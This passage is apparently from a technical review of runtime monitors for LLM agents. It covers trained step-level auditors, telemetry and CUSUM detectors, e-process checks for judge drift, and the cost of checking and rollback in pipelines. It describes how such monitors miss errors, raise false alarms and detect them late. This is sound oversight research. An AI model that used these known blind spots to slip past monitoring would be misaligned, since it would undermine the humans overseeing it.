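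The 1,114 failed runs come from two sources. For *planted* errors, the researchers took a good run, replaced a random step with a faulty one, and kept the run only if it then failed. They used four types of fault for maths and three for coding. For *natural* errors, they asked GPT-5.4 five times where a failed run had gone wrong, then had it check each suggestion three times. They kept a suggestion if at least two checks confirmed that the error was real, substantial, decisive and the earliest such error.

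They then trained Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. In the first, the model learned from pairs of prefixes that differ by one turn. In the website run, one prefix would end at step 1, where the right verdict is "continue", and the other at step 2, where it is "alarm, step 2". Because the two texts are almost the same, the model can't infer the right verdict from the task's subject or the writing style. Training made the right verdict more likely relative to wrong verdicts that the untrained model had produced.

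In the second stage, the model wrote its own verdicts and received a reward for each. An alarm on a prefix that contained the decisive error earned

R = w_s · exp( −(j − k*)² / 2σ² ) + w_a · r_agent

where k* is the labelled step and the two weights add up to 1. The first term is largest when the auditor names the exact step and falls off on either side, so a near miss earns partial credit. The second is largest for the right agent. A correct "continue" earned 1, and a wrong choice between "continue" and "alarm" earned −1.

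The first stage alone raised the score from 21.1 to 35.6, the second alone to 50.4, and both together to 66.4. Zhang and colleagues say they needed two stages because training with the reward alone made the model call every prefix safe. But they report a score of 50.4 for that version, so it did not always do so.

### What the scores measure

The score is an F1 that counts an alarm as correct only if it names the exact step. The best competing model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 46.6 without special training. The published rates imply these counts for the test runs:

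| | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with the exact step named | 97 of 163 | 88 of 163 |
| Failed runs with another step named | 28 | 54 |
| Failed runs with no alarm | 38 | 21 |
| Good runs with an alarm | 4 of 169 | 73 of 169 |

(The paper's written definition of the score leaves out alarms on good runs, but these two models' scores add up only if they are included.)

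AgentForesight located nine more errors than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but missed 17 more failures altogether. Most of its lead comes from interrupting only 2.4% of good runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is valuable, but these good runs were unusually clean because the filters had removed runs with invalid tool calls or incoherent turns. By contrast, most of the successful terminal runs of Zhao and colleagues contained a repaired error. Three of AgentForesight's four false alarms came in maths runs where a checking agent briefly reached a wrong result and then corrected itself. It would probably raise more false alarms on ordinary runs, which contain more such repairs.

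The planted errors may also have made the task easier. In the table, the shares of planted errors cover the whole collection.

| Type of task | Share of errors planted | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100% | 78.9 | 49.3 | 29.6 |
| Maths | 84% | 77.4 | 50.3 | 27.0 |
| Search and other tool use | 31% | 48.7 | 41.8 | 6.9 |

AgentForesight has a large lead where most errors are planted, but only a small one where most are natural. It may have learned to recognise the few types of fault that the researchers planted, since the test runs contain the same types. Search tasks are also harder to judge, but that can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score dropped by only about eight points.

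On Who&When, a test without planted errors, Zhang and colleagues report that AgentForesight named the right step 57.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 38.1%. These percentages seem to have different denominators, because they match 15 of 26 runs for AgentForesight and 16 of 42 for GPT-4.1. This is probably because each model's score covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm. The other models' scores suggest that the test had at least 43 runs. Out of 43, AgentForesight would have located 35% of the errors and GPT-4.1 37%. AgentForesight's alarms were more reliable, but it didn't find more errors than GPT-4.1.

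Zhang and colleagues also report a localisation error of 0.59 steps, compared with 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is the average distance between the step the auditor names and the labelled step, excluding failures without an alarm. It doesn't include the detection delay, so an auditor that waited until step 23 of the website run and then named step 2 would have a localisation error of zero despite a delay of 21 steps. An operator therefore can't tell from AgentForesight's scores how much time an alarm would leave to act.

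### Errors that show only against the requirements

Zhao and colleagues measured timing directly, with much less encouraging results. They cut 600 terminal runs, half of which had failed, at 2,659 points and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the prefix before each cut. Without revealing the outcome, they asked whether the run had already passed lock-in, the step after which the agent never recovered. When the model answered yes, it was right 82% of the time. But it recognised only 18.2% of the locked-in prefixes when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements.

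| Cause of the decisive error | Recognised with task name only | Recognised with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| External obstacle | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of capability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

Zhao and colleagues call an error *self-revealing* if it shows in the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent tries five times to download a package from a server that doesn't respond. A reader can tell that something is wrong without knowing what the package is for. A *specification-relative* error is visible only to someone who knows what the task requires. If an agent writes a table to a CSV file, nothing looks wrong unless the reader knows that the task asked for JSON. The mistake at step 2 of the website run was specification-relative.

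When the monitor was given the requirements, its false-alarm rate on early prefixes of successful runs stayed at 2 to 3%. The 18.2% figure therefore reflects the withheld information more than the limits of monitors, since anyone who deploys a monitor can show it the task. But even with the requirements, the monitor missed nearly four in five cases where the agent had ignored one, so a model may not compare each step with a requirement just because it is in the prompt.

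The median lead was zero steps, so the typical alarm came at lock-in, and the monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures in advance. This is partly because the researchers asked whether the run *had already* passed lock-in. The correct answer at any earlier point was no, so even a perfect monitor would never have had a positive lead. A monitor asked whether the agent had just made a serious mistake might have given earlier warnings. This monitor mostly confirmed failures, but the result doesn't establish that earlier detection is impossible.

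It is tempting to compare the 28.8% with AgentForesight, which raised an alarm in 125 of 163 failed runs, or 77%. The two figures measure different things:

| | AgentForesight | Terminal monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detect | Decisive error | Lock-in |
| What counts as a detection | An alarm at any step of a failed run | A correct yes on one prefix |
| Errors | Mostly planted | Natural |
| Typical run | 11.5 turns on average | 27 steps (median, failed runs) |
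| Special training | Yes, on similar runs | None |

An auditor that checks a run after every step can miss the error several times and still count as having detected it. The terminal monitor, by contrast, was scored separately on every prefix. Neither study ran its monitor on the other's data, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from AgentForesight's training.

### Monitors that read telemetry

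Calling a language model after every step is slow and can cost more than the agent. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors that take about 200 microseconds per step. They read *telemetry*, a few dozen numbers that the harness records about each step, including which tool the agent used, how long the step took, how uncertain the model was about its words, and a crude numerical fingerprint of the text.

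The main monitor learns only from healthy runs. It predicts the next step's numbers from the earlier ones and measures how far off the prediction was. It then adds up this surprise over time:

S_t = max( 0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ )

Here z_t is the surprise at step t, relative to healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. If κ is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when S reaches 3, a single step with a surprise of 3.5 triggers it immediately. A drift with a surprise of 0.8 at every step adds 0.3 each time, so it takes ten steps to trigger the alarm. The sum can therefore detect changes that are too small to notice in any single step, but only after a delay.

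That delay is a serious weakness in short runs. Dubey applied the monitor to AgentForesight's data, where 61% of failures end within three steps of the error. With a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of good runs, it detected 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms would. It detected 51% of the failures with at least nine steps left after the error, but these made up only 7% of the failures.

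The monitor also has to be calibrated for each agent. Dubey measured how well it separated failed runs from healthy ones using *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When he calibrated the monitor on an agent built on Qwen 2.5 and applied it to one built on Llama 3.1, its AUROC was 0.53 and it raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. After calibration on the Llama agent's own healthy runs, its AUROC was 0.89. A team that changed its model would therefore have to collect new healthy runs before it could trust the alarms.

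The paper's most impressive false-alarm figure came from a separate, non-statistical check that compares each tool result with the forms the tool can return. For instance, if a weather tool always returns a place, a date and a temperature, a result without a temperature would trigger an alarm. The check caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the information reaching the agent, and it flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. Its alarms nearly always came within one step of the fault. It also caught 44% of planted loops but none of the other planted faults. Like other checks of form, it misses a wrong value in the right format.

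Telemetry monitors and language-model judges miss different faults. In one set of runs, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge caught all 21 cases of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of the corrupted inputs. Dubey's telemetry monitor caught all the corrupted inputs in those runs but did poorly on goal drift. Running the lightweight monitor on every step and a judge on some of them is therefore more promising than using either alone, although this comparison covers few runs.

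### Learning from the final result

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains on only the final result of each run, whereas AgentForesight needs a labelled step for every failure. A language model helps once, before training, to work out how to extract fields such as the tool, its result and its status from each step. During a run, a small recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps, estimates the probability of failure within the next H steps without calling a language model.

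H determines which prefixes the monitor learns to treat as dangerous. With H = 3, these are only the prefixes within three steps of a failed ending. With H = ∞, they include every prefix of a failed run, even those from before anything went wrong. A larger H gives earlier warnings but sometimes catches fewer failures.

Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on web, terminal, customer-service and general agent tasks. They set the alarm threshold so that, on average, about 10% of successful runs would trigger it. The monitor caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. In one phone-support run, the agent had to restore picture messaging. It repeated the same repairs and never switched the phone from 2G to a faster network. PrefixGuard raised an alarm at step 13, and the run failed at step 20. In a successful run of the same task, the agent changed the network mode and the estimated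 risk stayed low.

An alarm from PrefixGuard shows that the run now resembles runs that failed, but it doesn't identify the step where the error began. Final results are also imperfect training labels. Huang and colleagues found that the agent had broken at least one of five policy rules in 21 of 265 successful retail runs, yet a monitor trained on results learns to treat these runs as good.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, tested the effect of labelling every prefix of a failed run as "failing". Their monitor uses counts of visible behaviour, such as repeated clicks and errors. It can also ask the agent ten times what it would do next and measure how much the answers differ. In one run, the agent had to set a due date in January 2030 and clicked "Previous Month" at step 8. Three steps later, the agent named seven different things to click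 across its ten answers.

Pan and colleagues trained one version of the monitor on final results and another on *key steps*. A key step is the first critical error that the agent never corrected, and only prefixes that include that step count as failing. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the key steps, and on 150 runs that people also labelled, its labels were within one step of theirs 80% of the time. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the version trained on final results wrongly stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while the version trained on key steps wrongly stopped about 28%.

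The improvement makes sense, because good first steps look much the same in failed and successful runs. But part of it may come from the fixed threshold of 0.5. Labelling by result marks more prefixes as failing, which raises all the risk scores and pushes more of them over the threshold. A higher threshold would remove some of those false stops. The comparison counts only false stops, so it doesn't show which version would catch more failures at the same false-stop rate.

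With false stops limited to 20%, the monitor trained on key steps caught about 44% of failures, counting only alarms raised at or after the key step and before the run ended. With a 5% limit, it caught about 24% on one benchmark and 23% on the other. Pan and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the same runs they scored, so a live monitor would probably do slightly worse.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

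A monitor can also appear to predict failure by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two bug reports that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor could appear to predict these failures without reading any traces, by giving every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9.

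The predictor's AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones. In 81 of the 100 pairs, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful one from the easy task, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair the tasks are reversed, so it ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 18 pairs each come from a single task and have equal scores, so each counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although the predictor's scores don't distinguish between attempts at the same task.

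Real benchmarks have many more tasks, which makes the problem worse. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, over 99.9% of the pairs compared different tasks or different agents. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same agent, monitors that read the early part of a run had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, at or barely above chance. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents. In their simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold applies to abandoning a run, and a false alarm would do less harm if it only prompted the agent to check its work.

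Other evidence also suggests that the useful signal comes late. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of a model's uncertainty separate failed runs from good ones most clearly near the end. By contrast, *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on a model's activations predicted failure from the first round of interaction. After one round, though, the activations contain a lot about the task and little about how the run is going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that such probes were also weak early on when comparing runs of the same task.

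This objection applies more strongly to PrefixGuard than to AgentForesight's results on planted errors. PrefixGuard's training and test runs can come from the same tasks, and Huang and colleagues have not measured its performance on new tasks, so some of its success may come from having learned which tasks are hard. Task difficulty is a less likely explanation for AgentForesight's results because each failed run was made by planting an error in a good run of the same task, and the researchers kept both versions in the same part of the data.

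## The trade-off between fast alarms and false alarms

When the evidence about one step is inconclusive, a monitor can wait for more before it raises an alarm. Waiting reduces false alarms but gives any error time to spread. Statisticians study this trade-off as *quickest change detection*, a field that grew out of quality control in factories.

### Adding up weak evidence

In the standard set-up, the monitor receives one observation per step, such as a suspicion score from a judge. The observations follow one probability distribution, p₀, before the error and another, p₁, from the error onwards. The *average run length* is the mean number of steps until a false alarm when no error occurs. The *expected detection delay* is the mean number of steps from the error to the alarm. The aim is the shortest delay for a given average run length.

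The best-known method is *CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum":

W_t = max( 0, W_{t−1} + log( p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t) ) )

Here x_t is the observation at step t. The logarithm, called the *log-likelihood ratio*, is positive if the observation is more typical of the period after an error and negative if it is more typical of a healthy run. The monitor raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold. Because W_t never falls below zero, a long healthy stretch can't push it so low that it hides a later error. Dubey's telemetry monitor uses a sum of the same form, with a measure of surprise in place of the log-likelihood ratio.

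Suppose that suspicion scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that their mean is 0 before an error and 1 afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio is then simply x_t − 0.5. In this invented run, the error happens at step 5 and the threshold is 4.6:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x_t | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
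| x_t − 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| W_t | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The high score at step 2 has no lasting effect, and the alarm comes at step 12, seven steps after the error.

The average delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

where D is the information gained per step, meaning the average log-likelihood ratio after the error. Its unit is the *nat*, and in the example D is 0.5 nats. For one false alarm per 100 steps, the delay is ln(100) / 0.5 = 4.6 / 0.5, or about 9 steps.

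The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. In the example, a threshold of about 2.8 would limit false alarms to one per 100 steps, with an average delay of about 6 steps, counting the faulty step. Even this delay is much longer than the median repair window of one step in the terminal runs of Zhao and colleagues.

### One strong check or many weak ones

If an alarm is early enough only when it comes at the faulty step itself, adding up evidence from earlier steps does not help. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, proved that the best rule in that case uses only the current observation. It raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio passes a threshold that a healthy step would pass with probability 1 / (average run length).

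In the example, that probability is 1%, which puts the threshold at a score of 2.33. Only 9% of faulty steps score that high, and no other rule can do better by this criterion. To catch 90% of errors immediately, the mean score after an error would need to be 3.6 instead of 1, which corresponds to 6.5 nats.

If an alarm one step later is still in time, the monitor can repeat the test and catch 18%. It could do slightly better by combining the two scores. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) shows that when an alarm counts only within a fixed window of steps, the best rule on average combines the evidence from only that many recent steps. A simpler version with a constant threshold comes close to the best possible result, but the paper guarantees this only for windows longer than about ln(run length) / D, which is again 9 steps in the example.

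A monitor that has to act within a step or two needs a strong check at the faulty step. A check that flags 95% of faulty steps and 1% of correct ones supplies about 4.2 nats of evidence, compared with about 0.5 for a check that flags two thirds of faulty steps and 20% of correct ones. In the website run, checking the directory at step 2 would have been strong enough, but a judge that rated the silence only slightly suspicious would have needed several more suspicious steps.

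### How quickly a monitor notices a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies this theory to RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. In the test set, 943 of the 2,700 answers contain a hallucination. Each observation is a set of 33 numbers for one token, including the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, as well as signals from a model that tests whether one text follows from another.

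Itkin estimates that these numbers carry 3.5 nats of information per token, which puts the shortest possible delay at ln(100) / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. This is rough because the formula treats tokens as independent and the information is hard to estimate. Another method gives 2.8 nats per token and a delay of 1.6 tokens.

In practice, p₀ and p₁ are unknown, so Itkin trained a small recurrent network to estimate the probability that each token is hallucinated. He used the log-odds of that estimate, minus a constant, in place of the log-likelihood ratio. The table compares this learned CUSUM with detectors that score each token separately, all at one false alarm per 100 tokens.

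| Detector | Hallucinations caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Non-linear score for each token | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Learned CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

Hallucinated passages average only about 11 tokens, so many would end before the alarm. If a missed hallucination is counted as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay rises to 56 to 66 tokens.

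The learned CUSUM raises the alarm 19 tokens sooner than the linear detector. Scoring each token better, with a non-linear score, accounts for about 13 of those tokens, and accumulating scores across tokens accounts for 4.5. The learned score still uses only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats available. At that rate the formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, but the actual delay is twice as long, partly because successive scores are strongly correlated.

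Itkin concludes that catching hallucinations with few false alarms is hard, but one false alarm per 100 tokens is not a low rate for answers of about 120 tokens. If a false alarm were equally likely at every token, about 70% of the answers without a hallucination would trigger one. False alarms also cause some of the misses, because an alarm before the hallucination begins counts as a miss. The learned CUSUM caught more hallucinations when Itkin allowed fewer false alarms: 19% at one false alarm per 50 tokens, 24% at one per 100 and 32% at one per 200.

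Random alarms would be a useful baseline. Suppose a hallucination begins at token 60 and the answer continues for another 80 tokens. Random alarms averaging one per 100 tokens would catch 30% of such hallucinations with an average delay of about 35 tokens, which is close to the linear detector's result. The learned CUSUM is much faster, but it catches an unimpressive share of hallucinations.

### Errors within a single run

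The theory assumes that the observations stay different after the change. In the website run, only step 2 was odd, and the agent then wrote web pages normally. If only step 5 in the invented run had an unusual score, W_t would rise by 0.9 and then fall by an average of 0.5 per step, so the evidence would usually be gone after two more steps.

Some errors lead to others. In the terminal runs of Rahman and colleagues, a wrong step was followed by another 58% of the time. If that rate were constant, a stretch of wrong steps would last 1 / (1 − 0.58), or about 2.4 steps on average. That would give a monitor more evidence than a single wrong step, but far less than nine wrong steps would.

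The simplest form of the theory also assumes that each observation adds new evidence. But a judge that misses an error once will probably miss it again, as the repeated gates in the financial pipeline did, so the real delay is longer than the formula predicts.

The average run length describes an endless stream, such as a factory's output, but the failed terminal runs had a median of 27 steps. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, 24% of correct 27-step runs would trigger one. Reducing that share to 5% requires an average of about 530 steps between false alarms, which raises the approximate detection delay from 9 steps to more than 12.

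The average run length also doesn't show how early false alarms are likely to come. A monitor that raised a false alarm at step 1 in 90% of healthy runs, and at step 991 in the rest, would have an average run length of 100. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) describes a stricter class of monitors that rules this out. If such a monitor has a guaranteed average run length of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t steps is at most t/b. For 27 steps and b = 100, the chance is at most 27%.

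### Drift across many runs

The theory fits better when a change affects every run from then on, as a new model version or a revised prompt might. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends monitoring deployed models for such changes, using one score per interaction instead of one per step. The monitor can then accumulate evidence over hundreds of runs. An alarm shows that the system has changed, but not which step of which run was wrong.

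The scores often come from a judge model, which can also change. If its provider updates it without notice, a drop in scores may mean that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses *e-processes* to distinguish the two.

An e-process works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on each observation that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop. The chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. For example, an alarm set to sound at a wealth of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the monitor runs. CUSUM, by contrast, will normally raise a false alarm eventually.

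Li's method uses 200 *anchors*, fixed items that people have already rated. The current judge rescores one anchor for every five positions in the stream. Changes to the product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings shifts, the judge has changed. After each anchor, the wealth becomes

E_i = E_{i−1} × ( 1 + λ_i (q₀ − g_i) )

where g_i is the gap on a scale from 0 to 1, q₀ is its average before monitoring began, and λ_i is the size of the bet, which the method must choose before it sees g_i. This version bets that the judge has become harsher, and a mirror image bets that it has become more lenient. With five rating criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so for a 10% overall chance of a false alarm, one of them has to reach a wealth of 100. If each anchor increased the wealth by 10%, this would take 49 anchors, or about 245 positions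 in the stream.

A separate set of e-processes monitors the product's scores. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, the method blames the judge. Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 rated assistant answers, with a change at item 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method reported judge drift in all 60 streams, after a median of 498 items. (Elsewhere the paper gives a detection rate of 97%, probably because two of the alarms came before the change.)

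The new judge was more lenient, so it could not have made the product look worse. A stricter scoring prompt could, which made it a harder test. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. The method also needs enough anchors. In a test with an artificial shift in the judge's scores, 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams in which only the judge had changed.

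Li also tested the common method of checking, after every new anchor score, whether recent scores differ significantly from the baseline. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of streams without any change, compared with 3% for the e-process, because each repeated test is another chance to raise one.

### Betting on whether a run will fail

Similar methods can monitor a single run if they predict whether it will fail instead of looking for the step where the error began. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores that a verifier gives after each step to estimate how much more likely the whole sequence of scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. The method doesn't assume that steps are independent, but it needs a few hundred finished runs for calibration. It also limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however many steps it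 has.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the method caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones when the false-alarm limit was 40%. Raising an alarm whenever the verifier's score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. The savings from stopping flagged runs are less convincing. On the maths problems in MATH, stopping them saved 16% of the tokens but lost 14% of the correct answers, which is only slightly better than skipping 16% of the problems at random. On the dataset where the method did best, it saved 20% of the tokens and lost 10% of the correct answers.

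*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents LeBet, a monitor that uses simple rules learned from past runs, for example that an agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. LeBet accumulates evidence when such a rule keeps firing. With a small coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, it saved 34% of the tokens and wrongly stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. The published percentages are consistent with 3 wrong stops among 22 such runs, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. LeBet is well suited to detecting an agent stuck in a loop, but a single silent mistake, such as the failed change of directory, would give it little or no evidence to accumulate.

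## Where to check, what it costs and what rollback repairs

A monitor that has to act within a step or two needs a strong check, and a strong check can take more time and money than the work it examines. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu et al., 2025) compares several ways of using language models to check an output. In some, the model that produced the output or a larger one criticises it, and the original model revises it. In others, the system collects several answers and takes the majority view, asks a judge to choose, or lets the models debate. In the worst cases, checking one output once multiplied the time by 28.9 and the price by 53.2.

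These are extremes, and they apparently come from different kinds of task, instruction-following for time and coding for price. They are also multiples of a low baseline, because a model with 8 billion parameters did the work and one of the checkers had 70 billion. Other checks need little computation. In *Opt-Verifier* (2026), a system that turns written problems into optimisation models, each kind of check used about 300 to 660 tokens on average, fewer than modelling or debugging. The directory check in the website run would have needed almost no computation.

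### Which steps to check

Ro and colleagues' system, also called Sherlock, chooses which steps to check on a limited budget. It works on pipelines that a planning model lays out as a graph of subtasks. To find out where errors do the most harm, the researchers ran each pipeline normally, damaged one step, reran everything after it and measured how much worse the final answer became. They damaged steps by changing the instruction, removing some of the context or replacing the output, in proportions taken from an earlier study of real failures. This produced more than 15,000 traces from over 100 graphs.

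Errors in the last step did the most harm, followed by errors in the first. Later steps often corrected errors from the middle, but steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable. The number of steps that used an output made little difference. Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this gave more accurate answers than checking random or evenly spaced steps.

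A simple mathematical model helps to explain why the last step needs its own check. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, assume that each step makes a new error with probability g, and that a check on its input catches an inherited error with probability ρ. In a long chain, the share of wrong outputs settles at

m = g / (g + ρ − gρ)

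With g = 0.04 and no checks, every output eventually goes wrong. Checks that catch half of the inherited errors reduce the share of faulty outputs to 7.7%, and checks that catch all of them reduce it to 4%. The remaining 4% are new errors, which a check on the input can't catch. At the end of the pipeline, no later step will check them either.

Sherlock's ranking leaves out how often each step goes wrong. Sherlock calls the steps it selects "error-prone", but its experiment measured only the harm caused by deliberately damaging a step. Suppose step A is wrong in 1% of runs and ruins the result in 90% of those cases, while step B is wrong in 20% of runs and ruins the result in 30% of those cases. Step A then ruins 0.9% of all runs and step B ruins 6%, yet Sherlock ranks A first. A team with labelled failures from its own pipeline could multiply the two rates for each step and rank the steps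 by the result.

### Choosing a check and running ahead

Sherlock also chooses a check for each step. It scores each option as

U = P − λC

where P is the expected gain in accuracy, C is the extra cost and λ is how much accuracy the operator wants in return for each unit of cost. A small model learns from past tasks which check is likely to score highest. The choice matters because some checks make answers worse. On HotpotQA, the small model was right 74.5% of the time without a check. When a judge model wrote a new answer based on several attempts, accuracy fell to 70.5%, but when the judge picked one of the existing attempts, accuracy rose to 75.5%.

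To save time, Sherlock starts the next steps while a check is still running. If the check takes 12 seconds and each later step takes 5, two steps can finish in the meantime. If the checker then revises the output, Sherlock usually discards those two steps and runs them again from the corrected version. When the checker confirms 80% of outputs, the expected waste is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 steps per check. *interwhen* (2026) similarly checks a single model's reasoning while the model writes it.

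Sherlock rolls back only for some revisions. For instruction-following and tool use, it compares the wording of the old and new outputs and keeps the later steps if the two are similar enough. For code and maths, where one changed digit can make a solution wrong, it always reruns the later steps, because Ro and colleagues found that similar wording is weak evidence that two such answers are equivalent.

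The table shows how much time running ahead saved on average, compared with waiting for each check.

| Benchmark | Time until all steps finish | Time until all checks finish |
|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (instructions) | −51.4% | −21.9% |
| OMEGA (maths) | −53.4% | −30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | −62.9% | −48.7% |

The right-hand column matters more to anyone who needs a checked answer. Both versions of the pipeline included checks, so these savings don't measure the overhead of checking itself. The slowest OMEGA runs gained little, with a saving of 5.5% at the 99th percentile.

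Sherlock's answers were 18.3% more accurate on average than those of pipelines without checks, and its checks cost 26.0% less than those of AFlow, which searches for a good arrangement of agents and checks. The evidence comes from small models released in 2024, so the best places to check may differ for current ones. Running later steps before a check finishes is safe only if those steps can be discarded. If one of them sends a payment, the harness has to wait for the check before running it.

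### How often to check

In a long run by a single agent, the steps may look too similar to rank, so the operator has to choose how often to check instead. Engineers who run supercomputers have worked on this problem for decades, because a cosmic ray can change a stored number without causing a crash. Their standard solution is to check the calculation at intervals, save its state if the check passes and return to the last saved state if it fails.

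Let r be the probability of an error at each step, c the combined cost of one check and one save, measured in steps, and W the number of steps between checks. For now, assume that the check is perfect and that returning to a saved state is free and harmless. Two costs then depend on W:

- Each stretch of W steps needs one check and one save, which adds c/W per step.
- An error occurs in a stretch with a probability of about rW, and the agent then has to repeat all W steps. The expected loss is rW × W, or rW per step.

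The overhead, meaning the extra work per useful step, is therefore about

c/W + rW

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives W = √(c/r) and an overhead of 2√(cr). If a check and a save together take as much compute as one step and 4% of steps go wrong, the best interval is √(1/0.04), or 5 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking and saving | Repeated work | Overhead | Overhead including repeated failures |
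|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| **5** | **0.20** | **0.20** | **0.40** | **0.47** |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.89 |

The last column allows for the possibility that the second attempt also fails. A stretch is free of errors with probability (1 − r)^W, so the agent needs 1/(1 − r)^W attempts on average, and the total cost per useful step is

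((W + c)/W) × 1/(1 − r)^W

The simple and exact formulas differ little for short intervals but a lot for long ones, and the difference also matters when checks use a lot of resources. For a check that uses as many resources as 53.2 steps, Sherlock's worst case, the simple formula gives an interval of 36 steps. The exact formula gives about 18, and a total more than eight times the resources of an unchecked run. Checking only at the end, or not at all, may then be better. If a check uses a tenth of the resources of a step, checking every one or two steps is best.

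The best interval is different for crashes because the system detects them at once. On average, a crash comes halfway through a stretch and wastes only W/2 steps, so the overhead is c/W + rW/2. The best interval is then √(2c/r), the classic result of Young and Daly. With the same numbers, this gives 7 steps and an overhead of 0.28. *Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) derives both formulas from a single model. Silent errors add more overhead because the system has to run a check to find them and keeps working on the bad result until that check.

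Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a similar formula for language-model agents in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. They estimated the costs from one set of tasks and used them to predict the best checking interval for another. The prediction was right at every checking cost they tried. However, an ordinary program did the checking, so the test shows only that the formula works in the easy case, where the check is reliable.

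### When the check makes mistakes

False alarms add modestly to the overhead. If the check rejects 5% of correct stretches, the overhead rises by about 0.05 whatever the interval, because longer stretches take more work to repeat but are checked less often.

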